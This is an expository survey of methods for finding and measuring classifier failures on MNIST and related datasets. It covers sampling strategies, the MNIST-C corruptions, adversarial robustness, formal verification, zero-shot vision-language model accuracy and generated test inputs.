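Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo made this comparison in *DeepSample* (2024), using MNIST and two sets of small color photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). They trained three networks per dataset and chose 200 images at a time, by random sampling and by seven other methods. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) introduced one of these methods, DeepEST, a search based on the idea that failures are rare and tend to occur near one another. DeepEST starts with a random image, then at each step picks either another random image or one that looks suspicious according to a risk score, such as low confidence.

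| Dataset | Average error rate (%) | Failures in 200 random images | Failures in 200 images chosen by DeepEST | DeepEST's advantage | Highest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.2 | 14.6 | 80.5 | 5.5 times | 13.7 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.1 | 57.3 | 108.7 | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.2 | 78.0 | 136.4 | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |

The last column follows from the error rate $p$. No search can find more than 200 failures in 200 images, so its advantage over random sampling can't exceed a factor of $1/p$. DeepEST found the most failures on CIFAR-100 but had its largest advantage over random sampling on MNIST. A paper that reports only one of these figures can make the same search look strong or weak.

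The choice of risk score also affects how many failures a search finds. DeepEST found only 35.9 failures on MNIST when it scored risk by how unusual the network's internal activity was rather than by the network's confidence.

Some methods don't beat random sampling. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl tested several that choose images to activate as many different parts of a network as possible. On digits and CIFAR-10, none of the methods based purely on network structure was meaningfully better than random selection. In Li and colleagues' comparison, most of the similar methods scored close to 0.5 on Fashion-MNIST, as a random order would, and one scored 0.32.

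When a classifier's error rate is very high, a search has little room to improve on random sampling. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) includes random sampling in a comparison of 13 selection strategies on language models that classify computer code. One of the models, used to detect security flaws, was only 46 percent accurate, so more than half of all random picks were failures. Even a perfect search would have found fewer than twice as many failures in the same number of picks.

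Random sampling also gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. A search picks too many failures, so its results overstate the rate unless someone corrects them. One correction divides each failure by the probability $\pi_i$ of choosing that image:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of images chosen and $N$ is the number available. An image that the search was ten times as likely to choose as a random one counts a tenth as much. The estimate can be unstable. When Guerriero and colleagues used confidence as the risk score, a confident failure had a very small chance of selection, so it got an enormous weight when one of their methods happened to pick it.

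### Counting faults as well as failures

Many failures can have the same cause, which Byun and colleagues call a fault. The fault may lie in the training data, the design of the model or the software used for training. Suppose one search finds 50 failures, all sevens with a crossbar, and another finds 10 failures with 10 different causes. Users would probably learn more about the classifier from the second search.

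Because a neural network's faults can't be located directly like a faulty line of code, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, estimate them by grouping similar misclassified images. They describe each image by the features that a network trained on photographs extracts from it, and add its true label and the classifier's output. They then compress these features, look for dense clusters and count each cluster as one fault. For a LeNet-5 digit classifier, 8,055 misclassified training images and 1,215 misclassified test images yielded 85 clusters.

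To check that a cluster has a single cause, the researchers added 85 percent of its images to the classifier's training data, retrained the classifier, and tested it on the other 15 percent. Accuracy on the held-out images rose significantly from zero, where it started because every image in a cluster had been misclassified. They ran this test only on the ten largest clusters of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, so the evidence for digits is indirect. One digit can also be mistaken for another in 90 ways, and because the clustering uses both the true and predicted labels, some of the 85 clusters may reflect little more than which digit was mistaken for which.

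Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between how varied a set of test images was and how many of them the classifier misread. When they instead grouped the misread images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault, one measure of variety did correlate with the number of faults. That measure is the volume spanned by the images' feature vectors, so a second, nearly identical seven adds almost nothing to it.

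A strong MNIST classifier makes too few errors for clustering to be useful. Twenty errors spread over several pairs of confused digits would form groups of one or two, and no clustering method could distinguish a shared cause from a coincidence in groups that small.

### Testing a deliberately weak classifier

The digit classifiers in these studies made many errors because their training left them well below the accuracy possible on MNIST. Guerriero and colleagues trained theirs on only 7,000 images, which left 60,500 to search and gave accuracies of 90 to 95 percent. In *ALT-MAS* (2021), a paper on choosing test images efficiently, stopping the training early cut a network's accuracy from 99.06 to 70.67 percent. *Estimating Classification Confidence Using Kernel Densities* (2022) used networks that trained for 400 steps instead of 10,000 and were about 88 percent accurate instead of 99.7.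 Weak networks suited that study because it was meant to imitate a harder problem in biology.

A weak classifier leaves more failures to find. At an error rate of 7 percent, finding a failure takes about 14 random images instead of 500, the test set contains about 700 errors, and 15 wrong labels hardly matter. Aghababaeyan and colleagues wrongly state that all the inputs in their datasets are correctly labeled, but the mislabeled MNIST images make almost no difference to their results because there are 1,215 test errors.

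Most of these failures are specific to the weak classifier. The LeNet-5 with 1,215 test errors was 87.85 percent accurate, while the LeNet-5 that Yadav and Bottou trained made only 82 errors on the same test set. At least 1,133 of the 1,215 errors, or 93 percent, are on images that a better-trained network of the same basic design classifies correctly. The obvious way to improve the weak network is to train it more, and no search is needed to discover that.

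A weak classifier could still be useful for comparing search methods, but none of these studies shows that the best method on a weak digit classifier is also the best on a strong one. Asgari and colleagues found that only some of the results from image classifiers held for models that classify code, and that a method's success varied a lot between tasks and models. Moving from images to code is a much bigger change than training a digit classifier for longer, so their findings are a reason for caution rather than direct evidence. A researcher could save a network at several stages of training and test whether the ranking of the search methods stays the same as the network's errors become rarer.

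In software testing, adaptive random testing picks each new input to be far from the earlier ones, and many papers had reported that it found failures faster than random testing. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, pointed out that all this evidence came from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with deliberately introduced changes. Once they counted the time spent computing distances between inputs, the method was highly inefficient even on trivial problems. When failures are common, a search ends before these computations add up, so the high failure rates had hidden the method's main inefficiency.

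Another way to get more failures is to keep a strong classifier and give it harder images. Byun and colleagues trained three digit networks that were about 99 percent accurate on ordinary MNIST digits. They searched a pool of 90,500 other digits, some from the larger EMNIST collection and some corrupted copies of MNIST digits. The networks misclassified about 11 percent of the digits selected at random, and 31 to 41 percent of those selected by ranking the uncertainty of the network's scores. Someone might use networks this accurate, but their errors count as failures only if people can still read the digits.

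## Stress tests built from handwritten digits

A classifier with a very low test error can still fail often when the digits change, even if people have little trouble reading the new ones. Researchers saw this before MNIST existed, in a 1992 competition for reading handwritten characters held by NIST and the Census Bureau. Entrants received training digits written by census workers. Systems that misread fewer than 1 percent of the census digits held back for checking misread about 10 percent of the competition's test digits, which high-school students had written.

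A difference like this between training and test images is a distribution shift. The students' digits were harder for people too, but people misread only about 1.5 percent of them. A system with 10 percent error would therefore make at least 85 percent of its errors on digits that people could read, even if it also misread every digit that people did. In the students' set of 58,646 digits, that is about 5,000 errors, compared with at most 20 for a strong classifier on MNIST's test set.

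Several things probably contributed to the shift. The students crossed their sevens far more often than the census workers did, and they may have taken less care because they wrote the digits as a short exercise in class. The program that cut the census forms into single digits was older and failed more often, so it may have discarded the hardest census digits before anyone trained on them. The winning team avoided the problem by training on a much larger private collection of digits instead.

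MNIST's makers removed the shift by mixing the two groups' digits, so testing on MNIST can't reveal the failures that the change of writers had caused. The shift is easy to restore because Yadav and Bottou traced every digit to its writer. The even-numbered images among the first 58,100 training digits come from students, and the other 30,950 training digits come from census workers. A researcher could train a network on only the census workers' digits and test it on the 5,001 test digits written by students.

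### Fifteen ways to alter a digit

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) is a broader stress test that alters MNIST's 10,000 test images in 15 ways, called corruptions. Mu and Gilmer modeled it on ImageNet-C, a similar set of altered photographs. They started with 31 corruptions, taken mostly from earlier research, and set each to a strength that made networks err but left the digit readable. They then trained networks on many combinations of the 31 and dropped corruptions that looked alike or caused similar losses of accuracy. They also favored corruptions that could plausibly happen, such as those caused by a moving camera or marks on the paper.

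Mu and Gilmer inspected the images themselves to make sure people could still read the digits. They also looked at random samples of one network's errors and judged most of them easy for a person to classify. This is weaker evidence than the judgments Northcutt and colleagues collected from five independent readers for the original digits, and it leaves the exact share of real failures unknown.

The table gives error rates in percent for three networks. The first is a standard convolutional network trained on ordinary MNIST digits. The second is the same network after further training on the 30 corruptions other than the one in that row. The third is a different convolutional network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes chosen to cause an error.

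| Corruption | Standard network | Trained on the other 30 corruptions | Trained against adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Translate (moves the digit off center) | 43.7 | 12.6 | 46.3 |
| Canny edges (keeps only the outlines of strokes) | 32.8 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Stripe (inverts a vertical band) | 8.5 | 24.6 | 37.5 |
| Fog | 8.3 | 3.4 | 34.8 |
| Zigzag (adds a jagged line) | 8.2 | 3.9 | 29.9 |
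| Motion blur | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Rotate | 6.3 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Glass blur (shuffles nearby pixels) | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Impulse noise (random black and white pixels) | 4.8 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| Scale | 4.0 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| Brightness | 2.7 | 5.0 | 55.4 |
| Shear (slants the digit) | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Spatter (covers small patches) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Dotted line | 1.9 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Shot noise (grain) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

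Across the 15 corruptions, the standard network's average error is 9.3 percent, about 12 times its error on the original digits. (Mu and Gilmer's average works out to 8.8 percent because it includes the unaltered test set.) The network makes about 14,000 errors on the 150,000 altered images, compared with 78 on the 10,000 originals. These errors are not independent, since each digit appears in 15 versions, but there are still plenty for comparing two search methods.

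Two corruptions cause more than half of the errors. Moving the digit off center causes 44 percent error, probably because MNIST's makers centered every digit, so the network never trained on digits near the edge. This would be a problem for a cheque reader that crops digits carelessly, but not for one that centers them first. Reducing the digit to an outline causes 33 percent error, which suggests that the network relies heavily on filled-in strokes. The other 13 corruptions average 4.9 percent error, still six times the error on ordinary digits.

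### Why more training did not solve MNIST-C

A known corruption is easy to train against. When Mu and Gilmer trained the standard network further on a single corruption, its accuracy on that corruption rose to between 98.6 and 99.4 percent. Training it on all 31 at once gave an average accuracy of 98.0 percent.

A corruption that the network has not trained on is a harder test. Mu and Gilmer trained the network on 30 corruptions, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each of the 31. Average accuracy rose only from 90.4 to 91.7 percent.

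Even that small gain came from very few corruptions. The error on off-center digits fell from 43.7 to 12.6 percent, perhaps because some of the other corruptions also move strokes. But the error more than tripled on resized digits and nearly tripled on striped ones. Across the 14 MNIST-C corruptions other than off-center digits, the average error rose slightly, from 6.9 to 7.5 percent. A team that has trained its classifier on a long list of corruptions therefore can't assume that the classifier will handle a new one, and can't use the same list to test whether it will.

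Mu and Gilmer tested five defenses against adversarial perturbations: three adversarially trained networks and two unusual designs that other researchers had proposed as more robust. All five had at least about twice the standard network's average error. One of the adversarially trained networks classified only 10 percent of the brightened digits correctly, no better than guessing, while the standard network classified 97 percent correctly. However, all three adversarially trained networks beat the standard one on outlined digits.

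A single summary score can hide this pattern. Mu and Gilmer also report relative corruption error, which compares how much accuracy two networks lose:

$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{E_c^f - E^f}{E_c^b - E^b}$$

Here $E_c^f$ is the error of network $f$ on corruption $c$, $E^f$ is its error on ordinary digits, and $b$ marks the same quantities for the standard network. The final score is the average over all 15 corruptions, times 100. The network that failed on brightened digits scores 579, so on average it lost almost six times as much accuracy as the standard network. More than half of that score comes from brightness alone. The standard network lost only 1.9 percentage points there, so the other network's loss of 88 points gives a ratio of 46. Anyone judging a paper that reports this score should also look at the results for each corruption.

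### Adversarial perturbations

MNIST-C applies the same kinds of change whatever the classifier. An adversarial perturbation is instead the result of a search for a small change that makes a particular classifier fail on a particular image. Researchers limit the size of the change so that the digit should remain readable, and they measure size in three main ways:

- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale where background is 0 and full ink is 1.
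- $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit of 1.5 allows a change of about 0.05 to all 784 pixels, or a complete reversal of two pixels.
- $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed, by any amount.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed change:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert \leq \varepsilon\big]$$

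where $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ the limit on its size. Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers run several attacks, which are programs that look for harmful changes, and count the images that survive. The result is an upper limit, because a better attack may find changes that the others missed.

The best-known early result comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which describes networks trained on images perturbed to cause errors. Against the strongest attacks in the paper, the MNIST network was more than 89 percent accurate and the CIFAR-10 network was 46 percent accurate. The attacks on the MNIST network were limited to an $L_\infty$ change of 0.3. By 2018 a stronger attack had reduced that network's accuracy to 88.79 percent.

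Digits are unusually easy to defend against this kind of change because nearly all of their pixels are close to 0 or 1. A change of 0.3 can raise a background pixel only to 0.3 and lower an ink pixel only to 0.7. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 then erases the change, except where grey pixels at the edges of strokes have ended up on the wrong side of 0.5. Ordinary photographs have many intermediate values, so rounding would destroy much of the picture.

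Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to others. They ran many attacks on the 2017 network, a standard network, and a network that rounds its input pixels. They also tested their own design, which has a separate generative model for each digit. Given an image, it searches each model for the closest match and picks the digit whose model fits the image best. The table shows accuracy in percent after all the attacks.

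| Classifier | Ordinary digits | $L_\infty$ up to 0.3 | $L_2$ up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99.1 | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Network with rounded pixels | 98.5 | 64 | 3 | 38 |
| Adversarially trained network (2017) | 98.8 | 88 | 35 | 0 |
| Schott and colleagues' design | 99.0 | 8 | 80 | 78 |
| The same design with rounded pixels | 99.0 | 77 | 39 | 82 |

Rounding alone raised robust accuracy from 0 to 64 percent under the $L_\infty$ limit. The 2017 network reached 88 percent at that limit, but the median change needed to fool it was 0.34, the same as for the network with rounded pixels. Its robust accuracy was 0 when an attack could change 12 pixels by any amount. Attacks could fool it on half of the digits by changing four pixels, but needed nine for the standard network. Schott and colleagues concluded that the 2017 defense had overfitted to the $L_\infty$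 measure.

If the 2017 network relies on something like rounding, that would also explain its results on MNIST-C. Mu and Gilmer point out that the network resists small changes by applying a threshold near 0.5. Brightening a digit can push the background above such a threshold, and thresholding leaves random black and white pixels unchanged.

Robust accuracy also depends on the size limit and the choice of attacks. If the $L_\infty$ limit had been 0.35 instead of 0.3, the rounded version of Schott and colleagues' design would have clearly beaten the 2017 network. For $L_2$ changes, one attack lowered the 2017 network's accuracy to 37 percent, but no other attack got it below 71 percent, so the network would have looked about twice as robust without that attack.

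On MNIST-C, Schott and colleagues' design classified brightened digits more accurately than the standard network did, but it misclassified 76 percent of striped digits and 48 percent of foggy ones.

Some of the successful attacks on their design may not have found failures, because the altered digits often looked partway between two digits and people might disagree about the correct label. The changes that fooled the standard network were almost invisible, so its errors do count as failures. Schott and colleagues also used random noise to make unreadable images that the standard and 2017 networks assigned to a digit with at least 90 percent confidence. These images have no correct label, so they aren't failures in this sense, but they show that a network can be confident even when an image contains no readable digit.

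### Proving that a region contains no failures

The robust-accuracy figures above date from 2017 and 2018, so they don't show what the best defense could achieve today. In 2026 MNIST is still a standard benchmark in the related field of formal verification, where researchers prove mathematically how a network behaves on every image in a region.

In an early example, *DeepSafe* (2017), Gopinath, Katz and colleagues grouped labeled images by similarity, splitting the groups until all the images in each had the same label. They then treated the space around each group as a region where the classifier should always give that label, and used a verification program to check whether it did. For each wrong digit, the program either proved that no image in the region would get that label or produced an image that did. On MNIST, they found some regions that were safe against every wrong digit and others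 that were safe only against certain ones.

A proof of this kind rules out any wrong answer in its region, while a clean random sample can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. But the region may cover very few of the digits people write, and if the classifier gets an image near the region's edge wrong, the correct label for that image may be unclear.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, indicate how much sampling can miss. They studied circuits, small parts of a network that closely reproduce the full network's output. They looked for circuits in a small MNIST network either by checking the match on sampled images or by proving it for every image in a region around them. Of the circuits that passed the sampled check, only 19 percent matched the full network throughout the region. This figure describes how well circuits match their network, not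 the robust accuracy of a digit classifier. But a failure search that tries a few altered versions of each digit could miss failures in the same way.

### Models that never trained on MNIST

MNIST is saturated for networks trained on its digits, but it can still be hard in a zero-shot test, where a model classifies the images without training on labeled examples from the dataset.

CLIP is a model that learned to match images with captions from 400 million examples from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that its zero-shot accuracy on MNIST was 88 percent. That is about 1,200 errors on the 10,000 test images, as many as the linear classifier at the bottom of LeCun's list of MNIST results. Even logistic regression on the raw pixels did better. CLIP read computer-rendered text well, but a search of its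 training data found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. The paper's explanation is that training on a huge and varied collection works only when new images resemble something in it.

*MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. Each model had to choose a digit for each of 1,000 MNIST images, 100 per digit.

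| Model | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Errors on 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL Max | 94.4 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 85 |
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 59.3 | 407 |
| CLIP, a small version | 21.6 | 784 |

None of these is a leading model at the end of 2026, and newer ones may do much better. Still, Qwen-VL Max made 56 errors on 1,000 images, where a strong MNIST ensemble would make about two. If labels are wrong at the same rate as in the full test set, only one or two of the 1,000 images are mislabeled, so label errors would explain few of the 56. The number of failures left to find therefore depends on the model as well as the dataset, and researchers looking for a vision-language model's failures on MNIST may find many.

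Some of those errors may depend on how the question was asked. Adding written descriptions of the digits and the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 91.5 to 86.4 percent, and LLaMA's from 59.3 to 40.2 percent. Mesabah and colleagues also used a setting that makes a model's answers partly random. It would help to repeat the question and vary its wording before recording a failure.

Mesabah and colleagues also replaced the single question with a series of simpler ones, such as how many loops the digit has, with each answer ruling out some digits. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 34.6 percent, and LLaMA's to 7.7 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The scoring program could not interpret some answers, which explains part of the drop, but allowing for these raised the average of the three vision-language models only from 23.9 to 28.6 percent. On a smaller set of images, GPT-4o answered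 63 percent of the simpler questions correctly when shown the image, and 80 percent when given only the digit's name. Because a model can name a digit correctly and still describe its shape wrongly, a researcher who asks it what its misread digits have in common should check the answer.

### The case for keeping MNIST

Speed is a good reason to keep using MNIST. Mu and Gilmer argue that small datasets remain important for early experiments, when researchers need to try many ideas quickly. Small images also make computationally heavy methods practical. To classify one image, Schott and colleagues' model tries 8,000 random starting points for each of the ten digits, then refines the best one for each.

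Handwritten digits are also useful for formal verification. Hadad and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on average to find a circuit with a proven match in their MNIST network, and about 50 minutes in their CIFAR-10 network. The comparison is not exact, since they worked with single neurons on MNIST and larger components on CIFAR-10, but the shorter time shows why a researcher might test a new proof method on digits first.

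Digits are also easy to judge, because almost anyone can tell whether a tilted or blurred 7 is still a 7. This matters most for failure searches that alter images, since someone has to confirm that the digit in each reported failure is still readable.

The main objection is that findings on digits may not hold for other images. Schott and colleagues' design reached 99 percent accuracy on MNIST but only 54 percent in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training more than doubled the error rate on MNIST-C, although in earlier work it had improved accuracy on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

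## Generating new images that a classifier gets wrong

A test input generator is a program that creates new images meant to be misclassified. Strong classifiers make few errors on MNIST, but a generator can start from any of the thousands of digits a classifier gets right and search for a similar digit it gets wrong. Unlike MNIST-C, which applies fixed corruptions, a generator can change a digit's slant, loops and stroke width together, and it tailors these changes to the classifier being tested.

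Nobody has labeled the new images, so if a program turns a 4 into something the classifier calls a 9, the classifier may have failed, or the program may have drawn a 9. Researchers therefore need to know whether each image is valid and label-preserving. An image is valid if people recognize it as belonging to the task, such as a readable digit. It is label-preserving if people still assign it to the class it was made from. Misclassifying an image that lacks either property is a false failure.

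### How the search works

The simplest generators change pixels directly. But most possible 28-by-28 images look like static, and a search that can change any pixel tends to drift toward them. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) compared such a search with their own tool, SINVAD, in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*. The pixel search produced digits covered in noise or plain noise, while SINVAD's results looked like handwriting.

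SINVAD uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together on ordinary digits. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. SINVAD searches among codes instead of pixels because most codes close to a real 7's code decode into something that looks like a digit.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used a search of this kind on several datasets. With an autoencoder, it runs as follows:

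1. Encode a labeled test image, decode it again, and check that the classifier gets the decoded image right. If not, discard it.
2. Make 25 copies of the code and add random noise to each.
3. Decode the 25 codes and score the images.
4. If any score is below zero, stop and report the image with the lowest score.
5. Otherwise keep the ten codes with the lowest scores. Fill the other 15 places by joining the first part of one kept code to the last part of another and adding noise.
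6. Return to step 3, for up to 250 rounds.

The score is the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its confidence in the strongest rival:

$$\text{score}(x) = p_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} p_i(x)$$

Suppose a classifier looks at a hastily written 7 and assigns a probability of 0.90 to 7 and 0.08 to 1. The image's score is the difference, 0.82. If a variant of the image gets 0.45 for 7 and 0.48 for 1, its score is −0.03, and the search ends because the classifier now outputs 1.

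The noise in steps 2 and 5 follows the rule

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \delta\,\epsilon$$

where $z$ is the code, $\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and $\delta$ is the step size. Maryam and colleagues tried a small starting step, one ten-thousandth of the range of code values, and a large one ten times that size. Whenever a round brings no improvement, the program doubles the step, and it returns to the starting size after the next improvement. It also keeps every number in the code within the range seen during training, since codes outside that range often decode into nonsense.

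The same search works with other generative models. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, here guided by a written description of the class. Both searches start from a random code and a requested class rather than a real test image, so an image's expected label is "7" only because the researchers asked the model to draw a 7.

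### One search on four datasets

Maryam and colleagues tried 100 starting images per generator on MNIST, house numbers (SVHN), small color photographs (CIFAR-10), and two classes of the larger ImageNet photographs. Two Mechanical Turk workers looked at each misclassified result and either chose a class for it or marked it as not belonging to the task. A total of 364 people took part. The table gives the results for the autoencoder. "Confirmed" means the workers found the image valid and still assigned it to its original class.

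| Dataset | Classifier accuracy (%) | Usable starting images | Misclassified, small steps | Confirmed, small steps | Misclassified, large steps | Confirmed, large steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.46 | 99 | 4 | 2 | 99 | 36 |
| SVHN | 95.20 | 66 | 33 | 7 | 66 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.38 | 39 | 32 | 5 | 39 | 4 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 75.00 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 75.00 | 25 | 25 | 21 | 25 | 15 |

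With small steps, the search succeeded more often where the classifier was less accurate. It found a misclassified version of 4 percent of the MNIST digits, 50 percent of the house numbers and 82 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs. On MNIST it ran for an average of 245 of the allowed 250 rounds per digit. At 25 images a round, it decoded about 600,000 images to find four misclassifications, and people confirmed only two of them.

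With large steps, every starting image ended in a misclassification on every dataset. The number of misclassifications is then uninformative about the classifier, and the result depends on what people see in the images. On MNIST, the workers confirmed that 36 of the 99 images still showed the original digit. Another 37 were readable digits that had lost their original label. The workers either rejected the remaining 26 or disagreed about whether they were digits.

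Large steps also nearly removed MNIST's disadvantage in computation. Judging by the average number of rounds, each confirmed failure took about 4,300 decoded images on MNIST, 5,600 on SVHN and 4,800 on CIFAR-10. People had to check about three misclassified images to confirm one failure on MNIST, compared with eight on SVHN and ten on CIFAR-10. Randomly checking ordinary test digits would take about 185 images per error at this classifier's error rate of 0.54 percent.

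A generator can therefore produce MNIST failures even for a fairly accurate classifier. However, finding 36 confirmed failures from 99 digits doesn't mean that the classifier would misread a third of the digits people write by hand.

The results for the other two generators show how much the share of confirmed failures depends on the generative model. Each entry gives the number of confirmed failures out of all misclassified images.

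| Dataset | GAN, small steps | GAN, large steps | Diffusion, small steps | Diffusion, large steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 of 8 | 42 of 96 | 6 of 44 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 5 of 36 | 15 of 83 | 15 of 66 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 46 | 5 of 69 | 29 of 78 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 23 of 85 | 23 of 85 | 39 of 86 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 36 of 87 | 44 of 99 | 65 of 71 | 63 of 73 |

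On MNIST with small steps, the diffusion model produced 44 misclassified images from 87 starting images, and the autoencoder produced four from 99. The classifier was the same, so the autoencoder's low count can't be due to the classifier's accuracy alone. But people confirmed only six of the diffusion model's 44 images. Maryam and colleagues suggest that this model, which had first learned from color pictures, adapted poorly to small grey digits. On CIFAR-10 it did far better than the other two. (The paper's text credits it with 32 times as many label-preserving images there as the GAN, but the counts are 37 and 5.)

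The steady rise from 4 to 82 percent can't be attributed entirely to the datasets or the accuracy of the classifiers, because several other things changed from row to row. Each dataset had its own classifier, except that the two ImageNet classes shared one, and the autoencoders ranged from a very simple network for digits to a much larger one for photographs. The starting images also differed in quality. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 86 percent accurate on real photographs but recognized only 39 of the 100 that had passed through the autoencoder, so many of the starting images were probably blurred before the search began.

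The workers' disagreements also make the share of valid images uncertain. Maryam and colleagues counted disputed images in the totals but not as valid, so an image that one worker accepted and the other rejected lowers the share as much as one that both rejected. Only two workers judged each image, and a third might have changed many of the verdicts.

### Why generated digits lose their labels

A search that stops as soon as the score drops below zero ends near the classifier's decision boundary, where the two highest scores are nearly equal. A good classifier's boundary between 4 and 9 should lie roughly where people also start to hesitate. Kang and colleagues designed SINVAD around this idea. They argue that a search confined to realistic images can't use methods such as adding invisible noise, so it can make a good classifier fail only by producing an image that people would also find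 ambiguous.

For each of 100 MNIST digits, the researchers made one altered version with each of three methods, SINVAD and two standard adversarial attacks, all near the same decision boundary. About 300 people rated on a five-point scale how much each image looked like the original digit and how much it looked like the digit on the other side of the boundary. Similar ratings for both digits meant that the image was confusing. SINVAD's version was the most confusing of the four images, including the unaltered one, in 55 of the 100 cases, compared with 25 expected by chance.

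The two ratings had similar totals for SINVAD's images (6.12) and real test digits (6.24). People evidently still saw digits in SINVAD's images but were less sure which ones. SINVAD is therefore good at finding where one digit becomes hard to tell from another, but less suitable for finding failures, because an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 has no correct label to compare with the classifier's answer.

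Images near the boundary can still expose a fault in training. Kang and colleagues mixed up some training labels between pairs of digits that networks rarely confuse, such as 6 and 7, and trained a network at each level of mixing. They counted how often SINVAD could turn one digit of the pair into an image that the network classified as the other. With up to 10 percent of the labels mixed up, this count had a correlation of 0.88 with the amount of mixing, compared with 0.53 for ordinary test error. On shrunken ImageNet photographs, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.45. Nobody checked the label of each generated image, but the count was still useful because it was used to compare networks rather than individual images.

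### False failures on other datasets

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five generators and asked 220 people to judge the results, with two people judging each image. Every search on MNIST and SVHN started from an image of a 5, and every search on ImageNet started from an image of a pizza.

DLFuzz adds faint noise to an image's pixels, while DeepXplore adds patches or changes the lighting. SINVAD changes the latent code that a generative model turns into an image, and Feature Perturbations changes the features computed inside such a model. DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, moves the curves' control points and draws the digit again. The table combines the study's figures on agreement, validity and label preservation into a count of confirmed failures.

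| Generator | MNIST, of 100 images | SVHN, of 100 images | ImageNet, of 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 98 | 35 | 19 |
| DeepJanus | 89 | 4 | not tested |
| DeepXplore | 69 | 41 | 17 |
| SINVAD | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| Feature Perturbations | 50 | 28 | 20 |

Every generator tested on both digit datasets produced more confirmed failures on MNIST. Among the images that people agreed were valid, 54 to 99 percent of the MNIST digits kept their label, depending on the generator, compared with 9 to 79 percent of the SVHN digits. False failures are therefore a general problem with generated images, and moving from MNIST to harder digits can make it worse.

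A generated image can be valid without keeping its original label. People judged 90 percent of SINVAD's house-number images valid, but only 9 percent of the valid ones were still fives. SINVAD had mostly drawn convincing pictures of other digits. The two judges agreed on whether an image was valid in at least 93 percent of cases on MNIST but at most 76 percent on SVHN, where the house numbers are small, blurred and sometimes include part of a neighboring digit.

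All the digits began as fives, so the figures may not hold for other starting digits. A 5 needs only one extra stroke to become a 6, while a 0 may be harder to turn into another digit. The ImageNet results are even more limited, with only 20 pizza images per generator.

On MNIST, more of the images from the pixel-changing generators kept their original labels, partly because these generators changed the images less. DLFuzz's faint noise leaves a 5 looking like a 5, so nearly all of its results are real failures in the sense used here. They may be less useful to a team building a cheque reader because, as Riccio and Tonella point out, such noise rarely occurs outside a deliberate attack or a faulty camera.

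### Checking images by program

Collecting human judgments is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to check validity automatically. The usual method again relies on an autoencoder trained on digits, which reproduces ordinary digits well and unfamiliar images badly. A program can therefore reject any image the autoencoder reproduces badly.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) applied such a check to three generators and rejected 42 percent of their images on average. It also found that invalid images can inflate neuron coverage, a measure of how many of a network's units a set of test images activates. In one example with a small digit network, 100 valid images activated 36 of the 52 units, and adding 100 invalid ones raised the total to 42.

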